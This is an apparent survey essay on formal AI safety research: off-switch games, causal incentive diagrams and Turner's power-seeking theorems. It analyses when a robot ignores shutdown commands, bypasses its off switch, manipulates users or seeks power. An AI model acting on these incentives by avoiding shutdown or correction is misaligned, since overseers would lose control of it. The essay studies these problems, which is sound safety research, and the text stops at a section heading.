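The robot's belief also has to be right. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that a robot can lose its incentive to follow shutdown commands if a programming error gives it the wrong reward function.

In one of Carey's games, the robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the human knows which. There is also a 10% chance that a sign error in the code makes the robot calculate the risky option as worth 2 or 54. Both are higher than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky option whatever the human recommends, and it ignores an instruction to shut down for the same reason. It remains uncertain about the human's preferences, but this doesn't help because every possibility it considers favours the risky option. The loss of 50 occurs 5% of the time, which lowers the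 average by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the human can't raise the game's expected value above zero.

The result changes if the designers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown instructions. The human can then ask for the safe option and shut the robot down if it does something else. This is worth 1 when the robot works properly and 0 when it doesn't, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can avoid situations where the switch works, it will, and the expected value is negative again. Rewarding the robot for shutting down makes even a working robot shut down. Carey also considered a reward exactly large enough to make the robot indifferent once it reaches the switch, but this fails if avoiding the switch brings even a tiny benefit.

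Carey notes that a wrong prior (the robot's initial belief) would cause the same problem, and the simple example confirms this. Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being good, but the robot believes the chance is 99%, and the human errs 2% of the time. Waiting would yield 0.58 on average, but the robot acts and gets 0.2.

The theorem still holds, since it assumes a correct belief, but it is less useful for safety because an off switch is supposed to work when other precautions have failed, including the programming of the robot's beliefs. Carey prefers a safeguard that depends on less, such as a small module that engineers can verify separately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had listed the effects of a wrong model as future work.

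### Other sources of information and the value of learning

In the game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call an important limitation. If there were another source, the robot might disable its switch, consult that source and then decide. In the example, a test that revealed U for certain would be worth 0.6, and waiting for a human who errs 5% of the time would be worth 0.55, so the robot would disable the switch and run the test. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on which sources of information are available and how well calibrated the robot is.

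Asking must also place no burden on the human. If each question reduces the payoff by 0.1 because of the human's time and annoyance, waiting for a rational human in the example is worth 0.5 instead of 0.6. If the reduction is more than 0.4, the robot won't ask.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025), a philosophy paper, gives two further reasons why an AI agent might not defer. First, it might not value learning. The theorem about free information applies to agents that maximise expected utility and expect to use what they learn sensibly. An agent that followed a theory of rational choice that gives extra weight to bad outcomes could prefer to stay ignorant. Second, even an agent that values learning might not be certain to learn our actual preferences. The game rules this out by assuming that a rational human's choice reveals the sign of U. In practice, someone might press a switch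 because they misunderstood the plan or because someone else told them to.

The second reason seems more serious for system designers. They can choose to build an agent that maximises expected utility, but they can't ensure that its users' decisions will always be good evidence of what those users want.

### Robots that know things humans don't

The original game also assumes that the robot knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues removed this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (AAAI 2025) and found that a robot may bypass its switch even when the human is perfectly rational.

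In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the robot knows whether the available code was written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. The payoffs for running the code are:

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
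| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always waits, the human has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0 the average payoff is −1, so the human stops it. On version 2.0 the average is +2, so the human allows it. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The human and the robot do better if the robot runs legacy code immediately and asks the human only when the code is modern. The human can then infer that any code the robot asks about is modern, and allows it only on version 2.0. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This is the only optimal strategy. The robot therefore bypasses the switch half the time, even though both players have the same goal and neither makes a mistake.

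Garber and colleagues also proved a more general version of the 2017 result. If the robot's observations add nothing to what the human already knows, always deferring is optimal, even if neither of them knows the full situation.

The robot sometimes defers less when the human knows more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the robot always waits if the human can see only the first digit of the version number, but runs one type of code without asking if the human can see the full number. The expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, so the human benefits on average but has less control over the robot. Expanding communication can also make the robot defer less. A robot that can report everything it observes can always defer, but with a more limited channel, adding a single possible message can change the best strategy from always waiting to almost never waiting.

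These results are about optimal play. A designer could still require the robot to wait, which would lower the average payoff by 0.75 in the file example. The theorem was attractive because safety appeared to be possible without reducing the payoff, but that is no longer true once the robot has private information.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives four conditions that together are enough for a robot of this kind to shut down when it should. They include that the robot controls whether it shuts down, that it knows what the human has observed, and that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown. An advanced system working with ordinary users is unlikely to meet all four.

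### Rewarding deference directly

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the robot five separate goals instead of relying on uncertainty. A corrigible robot lets people correct it or shut it down. The five goals are deferring to the human, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and being useful. They are weighted so that no gain in usefulness can make up for failing to defer.

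The first goal gives +1 for waiting and −1 for acting alone or switching off. Nayebi proves that the best policy in a one-step game is always to wait, for any level of human error and regardless of what each player knows. This guarantee is stronger than the original theorem's but less surprising, because the goal directly rewards waiting. In the toddler example, the car would have to wait for the toddler's decision.

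Nayebi shows that a corrigible robot can still do harm on average, because it obeys the human's bad decisions too. To prove that the human benefits, he has to assume that the human switches the robot off whenever they expect its action to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown is not harmful on average. He also extends the guarantee to longer games and imperfectly learned goals, with a limit on the probability of failure that depends on the size of the learning errors. Much of the problem then becomes learning the five goals accurately.

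The paper proves that whether an agent will ever violate corrigibility is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every agent and environment. The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program eventually stops. No algorithm can do this for every program. Given any program, one can build an agent that does nothing until the program stops and then violates corrigibility, so an algorithm that could check every agent would also solve the halting problem. It may still be possible to verify a particular agent.

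Nayebi claims that if the checker looks only a limited number of steps ahead, the question becomes decidable and a randomised algorithm can answer it quickly. The claim about speed is doubtful as stated, because the definition of safety requires the probability of a violation to be exactly zero. For example, an agent might guess a solution to a logic puzzle at random and misbehave only if the guess is right. This agent is safe only if the puzzle has no solution, and no known algorithm can determine that quickly for every puzzle. Repeated tests could rule out violations above some small probability, which may be enough in practice.

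Nayebi presented the work at the AAAI 2026 Machine Ethics Workshop. Nothing indicates that he submitted it to the main conference, so it doesn't show how reviewers there treat such proofs.

### What reviewers could check

The off-switch paper has no public reviews. Its authors may have received comments on a workshop version, which Nayebi lists in his references as appearing at AAAI 2017.

The published paper is eight pages long. A reviewer could write out every payoff in a six-entry table and check the main theorem in a few minutes. The preprint has the two cases reversed in its formula for a robot that is certain of U. Anyone who tries a number in the formula will notice the error, which doesn't affect the conclusion.

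The mathematics was also familiar. Many reviewers would have known the theorem about free information and could see that "The Off-Switch Game" applied it to a new question. They might have found this too simple, but the paper also included less obvious analyses of irrational humans and the trade-off for designers.

The paper therefore has both a tractable setting and a familiar formalism, which explain its acceptance better than a decidable criterion does. If the robot considers only finitely many values of U, a program can calculate Δ by adding up the terms, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't present this as a test for real systems. The AAAI paper by Garber and colleagues also has small examples and familiar mathematics. AAAI accepted it even though they prove that finding the best strategies in their game is NP-hard, which means there is probably no fast method that works in every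 case.

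## Graphical tests for agent incentives at AAAI 2021

The off-switch game has one decision and a human whose choices follow a known formula. Everitt and colleagues ask similar questions about cases where the formulas are unknown. Their tests use only a diagram of which variables affect which to determine whether an agent could have a reason to respond to a variable or to influence it. A negative result rules out the incentive in every model with that diagram, but a positive result shows only that the incentive exists in at least one of them.

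### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a graph of variables and arrows, with no loops. An arrow from one variable to another means the first directly affects the second. One variable is the agent's decision, and at least one is a utility, which the agent tries to maximize. Arrows into the decision show what the agent observes before it chooses.

In the paper's fairness example, a university uses a program to predict the grades of applicants. The graph is:

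Race → High school → Education → Grade → Accuracy

High school → Predicted grade ← Gender

Predicted grade → Accuracy

The predicted grade is the decision and its accuracy is the utility. The program receives an applicant's gender and high school but not their race. Among this imaginary university's applicants, race affects which high school they attend, the school affects the quality of their education, and gender has no effect on grades.

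A full model adds to the graph a finite set of possible values for each variable and a function for every variable except the decision. The function determines the variable's value from the variables with arrows into it and some independent random noise. The agent supplies the decision's function, which is its policy. Infinitely many models share the same graph, and the tests are about all of them.

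### Reading a graph with d-separation

The tests rely on d-separation, a standard method for telling from a graph whether one variable can carry information about another once certain other variables are known. It checks whether each path between the two variables is blocked, where a path can follow arrows in either direction. There are three patterns to consider.

In a chain such as Race → High school → Education, the first variable gives information about the last unless the middle variable is observed. An applicant's race helps predict their education, but it adds nothing to the prediction once their high school is known.

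In a fork, such as Predicted grade ← High school → Education, the two outer variables are related because they have a common cause, and observing that cause also blocks the path.

A collider, by contrast, blocks a path unless someone observes it or something it affects. In Grade → Accuracy ← Predicted grade, Accuracy is the collider because both other variables affect it. The prediction alone doesn't reveal the grade along this path, but anyone who knows that the prediction was "high" and accurate can work out that the grade was high.

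A single blockage closes a path. If every path between two variables is closed, the variables are d-separated, and they are independent in every model with that graph. Otherwise they are d-connected, and they are dependent in at least one such model.

### Four notions and their criteria

Value of information and value of control are both decades-old concepts. A variable has value of information if observing it before the decision would raise the best expected utility the agent can achieve. It has value of control if the agent could do better by choosing the function that determines the variable. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), a preprint that contributed to the AAAI paper, quotes an older description of value of control as what a decision-maker should be willing to pay a wizard to control the variable.

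The other two are new. A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that in some circumstances forcing the variable to a different value would change the decision. A variable has an instrumental control incentive if the agent's influence on it matters for utility. Specifically, for every optimal policy, expected utility would change if the decision stayed the same but the variable took the value it would have had under some other decision.

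Two of the criteria use a trimmed graph called the minimal reduction. It omits the arrow into the decision from any observation that cannot be useful under the criterion for value of information.

| Notion | The graph allows it for a variable X exactly when |
|---|---|
| Value of information | after adding an arrow from X to the decision, X is d-connected to a utility that the decision affects, given the decision and the other observations |
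| Response incentive | the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the decision |
| Value of control | the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility |
| Instrumental control incentive | the original graph has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility |

The first criterion applies only to variables that the decision doesn't affect, since otherwise the added arrow would create a loop.

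*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), another preprint behind the AAAI paper, introduced the new notions because the earlier ones overstated what shapes an agent's policy. For example, a recommender system's users' initial opinions can have value of control, since the system might benefit greatly if they had been different. But the system can't change the past, so this tells us little about what it will do.

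### Why the tests are sound and complete

Soundness is the easier half to prove. For value of information, suppose X is d-separated from every utility the decision affects. Then, once the other observations and the action are fixed, the probabilities of those utilities don't depend on X. The remaining utilities don't depend on the action, so an action that is best for one value of X is best for all of them. The agent can therefore ignore X without losing anything, whatever the numbers in the model.

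To prove completeness, one has to show that whenever the test allows X to be valuable, a model can be built in which it is. In the simplest case, X affects the utility directly. For example, suppose X is a fair coin flip and the agent gets a utility of 1 for naming the result. An agent that sees the coin gets 1, and one that doesn't gets 0.5 on average, so X is worth 0.5.

The path from X to the utility may also run through a collider that the agent observes. Suppose X shows the result of one fair coin, and the collider shows only whether it matches a second. The agent earns 1 for naming the second coin's result. It can work this out from both observations but can only guess from the collider alone, so X is again worth 0.5. For longer paths, Everitt and colleagues add more coins in the same way. They set variables that the construction doesn't use to a constant.

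This construction is necessary because d-connection guarantees only that X and the utility are dependent in some model. X might affect how much the utility varies without affecting its average, and then knowing X wouldn't help an agent that maximises expected utility. According to Everitt and colleagues, Nielsen and Jensen's attempted proof from 1999 had this gap. The 1999 paper's criterion, read literally, was also wrong, and would not have identified the high school as useful in the grade example.

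### Predicting grades

The grade predictor observes a student's high school and gender. The high school is useful because it affects education and therefore the grade, but gender is not useful. One path from gender to accuracy runs through the predicted grade, and it is closed because the test treats the predicted grade as known. Another path runs from gender to the predicted grade, back to the high school and on to education. The predicted grade is a collider on this path, so treating it as known lets information through, but the observed high school closes the path. The minimal reduction therefore leaves out the arrow from gender to the predicted grade.

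It keeps the path from race through high school to the predicted grade, so the graph allows a response incentive on race. Under the definition of counterfactual fairness by Kusner and colleagues (2017), a decision is unfair if changing a person's race or gender would have changed it. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy is unfair in this sense exactly when there is a response incentive on the sensitive attribute.

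For example, suppose half of the applicants went to strong schools, where 90% later get high grades, and half to weak schools, where 30% do. The best policy predicts "high" for the first group and "low" for the second, and is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that there are two racial groups of equal size, and that 80% of one and 20% of the other went to strong schools. Adding race as an input would not improve the program's accuracy, because the school is already an input. Race therefore has no value of information, but changing an applicant's race could change their school and therefore the prediction.

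The paper's remedy is to hide the high school from the program. This removes the response incentive on race, but it also lowers accuracy to 60% in the example, which Everitt and colleagues don't discuss. Accuracy falls because gender is the only observation left and it is useless, so the best policy makes the same prediction for everyone. Race also becomes valuable to know, because a program with access to it could predict "high" for one group and "low" for the other and be right 68% of the time. Everitt and colleagues do warn about this second effect, since a program may pick up race from unexpected correlations in its other inputs.

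The same example shows that a positive test result does not prove an incentive exists. If 60% of students from weak schools got high grades instead of 30%, as they plausibly could, the best policy would predict "high" for everyone. There would then be no response incentive on race, although the graph still allows one.

A negative result means only that some optimal policy ignores gender. Another optimal policy could still use gender to break ties, and a program trained on a small sample could use it because of a chance pattern in the data.

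### Recommending posts without changing opinions

In the safety example, an algorithm chooses posts to show a user and tries to maximise clicks. The user's original opinions affect a model of those opinions, which the algorithm observes. The posts and the original opinions determine the user's later, influenced opinions. Clicks depend on the posts and the influenced opinions.

The designers don't want the algorithm to make users easier to predict by making them more extreme. But the graph has a directed path from the posts through the influenced opinions to clicks, so it allows an instrumental control incentive on those opinions. It doesn't allow one on the original opinions, because the posts cannot affect them.

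Suppose the user is calm to begin with, calm posts keep them calm, and provocative posts make them agitated. Their chances of clicking are:

| | Calm user | Agitated user |
|---|---|---|
| Calm post | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Provocative post | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The best policy is to show the provocative post, which agitates the user and gets a click with probability 0.7. If the user saw the same post but held the opinions they would have had after a calm post, the probability would be 0.4, so the algorithm benefits from changing the user's opinions.

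Everitt and colleagues suggest instead rewarding the algorithm for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The influenced opinions then have no path to the utility, so the incentive disappears. In the example, the user starts out calm and more likely to click on the calm post, so the algorithm shows that one.

The prediction has to be about the user as they were before seeing any recommendations. If engineers train the model on clicks from people who have already read many recommended posts, its predictions will include the effects of those posts. The paper suggests predicting how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

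Even then, the redesign doesn't guarantee that opinions stay the same, because the definition ignores side effects. If the calm user clicked on provocative posts 60% of the time, the redesigned algorithm would show them and the user would become agitated, even though the algorithm would gain nothing from the agitation.

Everitt and colleagues relate the example to the worry that an advanced system might manipulate its objective or its overseer. Such a system would have an instrumental control incentive on whichever one it manipulated. But a response incentive can be desirable. The off-switch theorem gives conditions under which a robot benefits from leaving control of its off switch to a human, and a graph can show whether a system could have any incentive to respond to such a switch.

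### What a computer can check and what a person has to decide

The paper doesn't state running times, but the tests run in polynomial time. A search for a directed path needs to follow each arrow at most once, and standard methods check d-separation in time proportional to the size of the graph. Building the minimal reduction takes one such check per observation, so with k observations, n variables and m arrows, the total time is at most proportional to k(n + m). Everitt and colleagues mention an open-source Python package for working with these diagrams.

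Because the criteria are complete, the theorems make it possible to determine with a finite check whether any model with a given graph has a certain incentive. Trying the models one by one would not work, because there are infinitely many.

The tests can also save work in finding a good policy. With ten yes-or-no observations, an agent may face 1,024 different situations and need a decision for each. If the graph shows that five of the observations are useless, the agent has only 32 situations to distinguish.

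A person has to draw the graph, since the paper gives no algorithm for doing so. The result depends on that person's assumption that gender doesn't affect grades. If teachers at the university marked men and women differently, the graph would have an arrow from gender to grade, gender would be useful to the predictor, and the graph would allow a response incentive on gender.

Data may not be enough to determine which graph is right. Suppose that in one graph, a coin toss determines Y, and X is a copy of Y. In a second graph, the coin determines X, and Y is the copy. The agent sees X in both. The two graphs produce identical data under every policy, but forcing Y to change would alter what the agent sees only in the first, so Y can have a response incentive only in that graph. Everitt and colleagues use a pair of graphs like this to argue that the arrows must represent causes and not just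 correlations.

Drawing every arrow that might exist is safe, because extra arrows between variables other than the decision can only add possible incentives, but the resulting graph may rule out almost nothing. "Agent Incentives: A Causal Perspective" argues that many causal relationships follow from how engineers design the agent and its objective. This is convincing for the redesigned recommender, where the engineers choose what the reward depends on, but less so for what determines a student's grade.

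They also acknowledge that the tests can't compare the strength of two incentives, and that the diagrams are poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time.

### More than one decision

The 2021 criteria apply to graphs with a single decision. They can cover a Markov decision process if one treats the choice of a whole policy as that decision, but the graph then can't show what the agent learns between steps.

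*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proved the first complete criterion for graphs with several decisions. It covers only value of information, and only "soluble" graphs, in which the agent can always choose the best rule for a later decision without knowing the rules it followed earlier. A graph is soluble whenever the agent remembers all its past observations and decisions. The test removes useless observation arrows one at a time, because removing one can make another useless, until no useless ones are left.

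The criterion excludes observations of the agent's own past decisions. Suppose an agent makes two decisions that jointly determine its utility. It can choose the best pair of actions in advance, so it doesn't need to remember the first decision when making the second, although the graph makes this seem necessary.

An agent that forgets what it has seen may need to remember its past decisions. In an example from *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024), an agent sees a coin toss when making its first decision but not when making its second, and it earns 1 if the second decision matches the coin. If it can see its first decision, it can use that decision to record the result and always match the coin. Otherwise it matches half the time. Lee and Bareinboim had earlier given a sound criterion for graphs like this, but nobody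 has shown that it is complete. Carey and colleagues proved that one of its conditions is necessary and left the others open.

### Theorems about what capable agents must have learned

The incentive tests take a causal graph as given. Related theorems in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) show that one could in principle recover such a graph from the behaviour of a sufficiently adaptable agent.

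Suppose an agent earns 1 for carrying an umbrella when it rains or leaving it at home when it doesn't. To find out how likely the agent thinks rain is, we tell it that we will leave the weather alone with probability p and otherwise make it rain. If the natural chance of rain is r, the overall chance is 1 − p(1 − r), and a good agent carries the umbrella while this is above one half. If the agent stops carrying it once p passes 0.625, then 0.625(1 − r) = 0.5, so r = 0.2. If we repeat the procedure after forcing a barometer to read low and still get 0.2, the barometer doesn't cause rain.

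Richens and Everitt generalise this idea. They describe the agent's task with a causal influence diagram and assume that the agent makes optimal decisions under every mixture of simple changes to the variables. For almost all models, its decisions then reveal the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that affects its utility. If the agent is only nearly optimal, its decisions reveal an approximation. When the agent's shortfall from optimal performance is small, the error in this approximation grows in proportion to it. The theorem covers only decisions that affect utility directly, such as predictions, not actions that affect it by changing the environment.

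Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, extend the approach to agents that act over many steps. Here the agent has to achieve any goal from a large set, and the method recovers the transition probabilities of its environment. One offers the agent a choice between two goals, such as "at most 30 of the next 100 attempts succeed" and "more than 30 succeed". Its first action shows which goal it is pursuing. By varying the threshold until the agent switches, one learns roughly how often an attempt succeeds. If P is the true probability, the error is at most

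√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the largest number of subgoals the agent can handle in sequence and δ measures how far it may fall short of the best possible success rate. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.075. The result doesn't hold for agents that care only about the next step. They can be optimal without their behaviour revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

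The 2025 theorem assumes a deterministic agent that observes its whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, although for randomised agents δ has to be below one half.

These results partly answer the objection that nobody knows the right causal graph. If an agent is capable enough, its policy already contains information about the graph. But extracting that information would require finding out what the agent would do under a huge range of changes or goals, and Richens and colleagues leave scalable methods to future work. Their theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan.

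Unlike *Agent Incentives*, the papers also have some empirical content. Richens and Everitt tested their method on simulated data from 1,000 randomly generated decision problems, which is closer to a calculation than to a test of a trained system. The 2025 ICML paper is not theory-only, because Richens and colleagues trained agents in an environment with 20 states and five actions and then recovered its transition probabilities. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still shrank at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

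The experiment showed whether the method works for agents that are good on average but sometimes terrible, which the proof could not establish. It may also have been included partly because machine learning conferences normally expect papers to have experiments.

### The AAAI track and its reviewers

AAAI's record of *Agent Incentives* lists the keywords "Safety, Robustness & Trustworthiness" but doesn't show who reviewed the paper or how the organisers chose the reviewers. The paper was in the philosophy and ethics track, which makes it more likely that some reviewers worked on fairness or ethics. Those reviewers would have known the kind of problem in the grade example and the definition of counterfactual fairness used in the theorem. They may also have been able to judge the mathematics, because counterfactual fairness is defined with causal models and people who study it often know d-separation.

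The published version gives short soundness arguments for three of the four criteria, including a one-paragraph argument for instrumental control incentives. It leaves all four completeness proofs to the supplement, so a reviewer who read only the main text would have had to take completeness on trust.

There were other reasons for confidence. Part of the work had already appeared at an AI safety workshop at AAAI 2020. Everitt and colleagues also note that two papers co-authored by Elias Bareinboim independently proved the completeness result for value of information after the 2019 preprint. Both appeared at NeurIPS 2020, one on imitation learning and the other on choosing which variables to observe and control. So researchers outside AI safety were using the same mathematics and thought this theorem was worth proving.

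*Agent Incentives* combines a tractable setting, a familiar formalism and a decidable criterion, so its acceptance alone can't show which of them mattered. In 2022 AAAI also published a sequel by van Merwijk and colleagues, which kept the influence diagrams and the graphical test but dropped the restriction to a single decision and needed much more complicated proofs. This counts somewhat against the idea that reviewers accept such papers because the models are small, but the two papers share two authors, and the second could cite the first as evidence that AAAI was interested in the subject.

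## Theorems on power-seeking at NeurIPS 2021 and 2022

The incentive tests deal with one agent and one objective at a time. Turner and colleagues instead asked how many of the possible reward functions in a given environment make it optimal to avoid shutdown and keep options open. For finite MDPs with a certain symmetry, they proved that at least as many reward functions favour this behaviour as oppose it, and in some environments the majority is large. Critics have mostly accepted the counting but disputed its relevance to the AI systems people train, and Turner himself now doubts that it is very relevant to them.

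In an earlier experiment, Turner had penalised agents for changing their ability to achieve randomly generated goals. The penalty also stopped them from doing damage that nobody had told them to avoid, such as irreversibly pushing a box into a corner. He told the AI safety podcast AXRP that he wrote the second paper to find out what about the structure of the world causes this.

### Power as average optimal value

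Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve goals in general. They measure the power of a state s by how well an optimal agent would do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R is a reward function, which gives each state a reward. It is drawn at random from a distribution, and E is the average over that distribution. V*(s, γ) is the highest total reward any policy can obtain from s when each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, the discount rate. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent is already there and can't change that.

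The factor (1 − γ)/γ at the front turns a discounted total into an average per step. A reward of 1 at every future step would add up to γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), which the factor scales back to 1. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A robot stands in a hall with three doors, each leading to a room the robot can never leave. The robot knows its reward function, so it picks the best room. The hall's POWER is therefore the average of the highest of three random numbers, which is 3/4. With k rooms it would be k/(k + 1). A robot that is switched off has only one possible future, so its POWER is 1/2, the lowest value here.

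Which option gives an agent more POWER also depends on its patience, represented by the discount factor γ. *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, 2019), a preprint that became the NeurIPS paper, compares a choice between two rooms now with a choice between three rooms after one step of waiting. The first has a POWER of 2/3 and the second ½(1 − γ) + ¾γ, so waiting gives more POWER only if γ is above 2/3.

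POWER describes what an optimal agent could do, but real agents may not know how to do it. Someone buying a lottery ticket could, under some policy, pick the winning one, but few people would say that the buyer has the power to win. An appendix to the 2021 paper therefore defines a version of POWER that counts only what the agent knows how to achieve. Its example has five end states, two of which are extremely hard to find. With the random rewards used above, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2, one that can find three of the end states scores 3/4, and one that can find all five scores 5/6. The main theorems use the original definition, so they assume that every agent has complete knowledge of its environment.

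### The symmetry condition and the counting proof

A robot can either switch itself off or go to a hall, from which it can enter room A, B or C. Being off and being in any of the rooms are end states, which the robot never leaves, and the robot is so patient that only its end state matters.

There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four end states. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of them, because the other three rewards can then go to the rooms in any order. A room has the highest reward in the other 18, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in three-quarters of the assignments.

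The proof works by swapping rewards. In any assignment where shutdown is best, exchanging the rewards of shutdown and room A makes room A best. Different assignments stay different after the swap, because repeating it restores the originals, so at least as many assignments favour a room as favour shutdown. Swapping shutdown's reward with that of B or C gives two more groups of assignments. The three groups don't overlap, because a different room is best in each, and together they contain all 18 assignments that favour a room.

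Turner and colleagues apply the same idea to any reward function or distribution of reward functions. Rearranging its rewards among the states produces a set of versions that they call its orbit. They say an inequality holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly satisfy it as strictly reverse it. "Most" can therefore mean exactly half, and ties don't count either way. Every rearrangement has equal weight, however unlikely a designer would be to choose it.

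The symmetry condition requires the larger set of options to contain a copy of the smaller. Each policy has a list of how often it would visit each state, with later visits discounted. A list is useful if it is the single best one for at least one reward function. The larger set contains a copy of the smaller if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every useful list in the smaller set into one in the larger.

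| Hypothesis | Conclusion for most reward functions |
|---|---|
| The futures available from one state contain a copy of those available from another | The first state has at least as much POWER, at every discount rate |
| Two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and one part contains a copy of the other | The action leading to the larger part gives at least as much POWER and is at least as likely to be optimal, at every discount rate |
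| One set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, and the remaining outcomes share no states with either | An agent maximising its average reward is at least as likely to end up in the larger set |
| The agent can make sure of ending in at least one other state where it can stay for ever | An agent maximising its average reward tends not to end up in any given end state |

The last result follows from the one before it and bears most directly on shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate it with the video game Pac-Man. Touching a ghost ends the game in one state, while staying alive lets the player reach many others, so most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score, make it optimal to avoid the ghost.

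*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's forum post about the work, has a similar example from tic-tac-toe. In one position, five of the six possible moves end the game immediately, and the sixth leaves five other endings available. If each of the ten endings is equally likely to be the best, the move that continues the game is optimal for half of all goals, and each of the other moves is optimal for a tenth.

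### One shutdown state or several

The result for the robot depends on treating shutdown as a single state. Suppose instead that the model distinguishes being off in the kitchen from being off in the garage, and that the robot can choose between them. There are now five end states and 120 ways to assign five different rewards. One of the two shutdown states is best in 48 of them, or 40%. The share keeps growing as the model divides shutdown more finely:

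| Shutdown states | Rooms | Assignments of rewards | Shutdown is best in | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 2 | 3 | 120 | 48 | 40% |
| 3 | 3 | 720 | 360 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 40,320 | 25,200 | 62.5% |

With five shutdown states, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour switching off. The theorem is true in every row, and the rows differ only in how someone chose to describe the robot's situation.

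A model with a single shutdown state is reasonable if the reward depends only on what the robot senses, because a robot that is off senses nothing. It is less reasonable if the reward depends on the state of the world. A robot can tidy the house and then switch off, or switch off and leave the mess, and a reward function may assign these outcomes different rewards. But dividing the world more finely also adds states in which the robot is still running. If the robot could leave the house in any of a hundred arrangements and be either on or off in each, there would be a hundred states with it on and a hundred with it off. The count would favor staying on only if there were further arrangements that the robot could maintain only while running.

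There are probably many such arrangements in the real world, where a running machine can keep repairing, defending or adding to things, but the theorem doesn't establish this. Turner acknowledges the assumption in a post, writing that shutdown is rarely optimal "if we represent hard shutdown as a single terminal state".

### Cases the theorems don't cover

Optimal agents don't always head for the state with the most power, although the title of the 2021 paper suggests they do. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, gives an example in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the second is optimal for two-thirds of goals. In one environment with these numbers, an agent can go straight to a crossing with two exits, or to a lounge where it can either stay for ever or walk on to the crossing. The lounge has more power because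 it offers three possible endings. But staying there is the best ending for only a third of goals, and for the rest, going through the lounge wastes a step.

The theorem about keeping options open doesn't apply here because the agent can reach both exits whichever action it takes, so the two actions don't lead to separate parts of the environment. Shutdown usually doesn't have this problem, since a robot that is off can't do anything else.

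Critics in forum discussions before the paper's acceptance raised a similar case, in which a car on a one-way street with five positions can stay where it is for ever or move on. Staying in the first position keeps all five endings available, so it has the most power. But for four-fifths of goals, the best ending is further along and the car should move. The critics wanted a simple description of the environments covered by the abstract, and reasons to think that those environments matter. Turner replied that the overlap between the options ruled out this case, and agreed that the paper should have explained the condition better. He added that the theorem about long-run outcomes still correctly predicts that, for most goals, the best ending is not the last position.

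Randomness is a more serious limitation. The symmetry condition requires the numbers in the lists of visits to match exactly. A robot that switches off spends all its remaining time in one state, so a copy of that outcome needs another state that the robot can reach with certainty. If chance always affects where a running robot ends up, there may be no such state.

The conclusion itself can then fail. Suppose the robot can switch off or pull one of two levers. The first lever leads to room A with probability 0.9 and room B with probability 0.1, and the second has these probabilities reversed. The rewards 0, 0.95 and 1 can be assigned to shutdown and the two rooms in six ways. Shutdown is optimal in the two where its reward is 1. It is also optimal in the two where its reward is 0.95, because the better lever is worth only 0.9 on average. Shutdown is therefore optimal in four of the six, which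 is most of the orbit. If the levers worked perfectly, it would be optimal in only two. With rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, most of the orbit favours staying on even with the imperfect levers, since shutdown is optimal in only two of the six. But the theorems' conclusion covers every orbit, so the first set of rewards is a counterexample to it when the levers have a 10% chance of error.

The critics and Turner also disagreed about a robot walking through a room with a vase. Turner and colleagues suggested that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking the vase, since breaking it removes options. One critic objected that many reward functions ignore the vase, and that each one favouring an intact vase has a matching one favouring a broken vase. Turner then made a narrower claim, that most reward functions don't make it optimal to break the vase immediately. This is easier to defend because a robot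 that leaves the vase alone at first can still break it later, but it gives less assurance that the vase will survive.

### How the claims changed between 2019 and 2021

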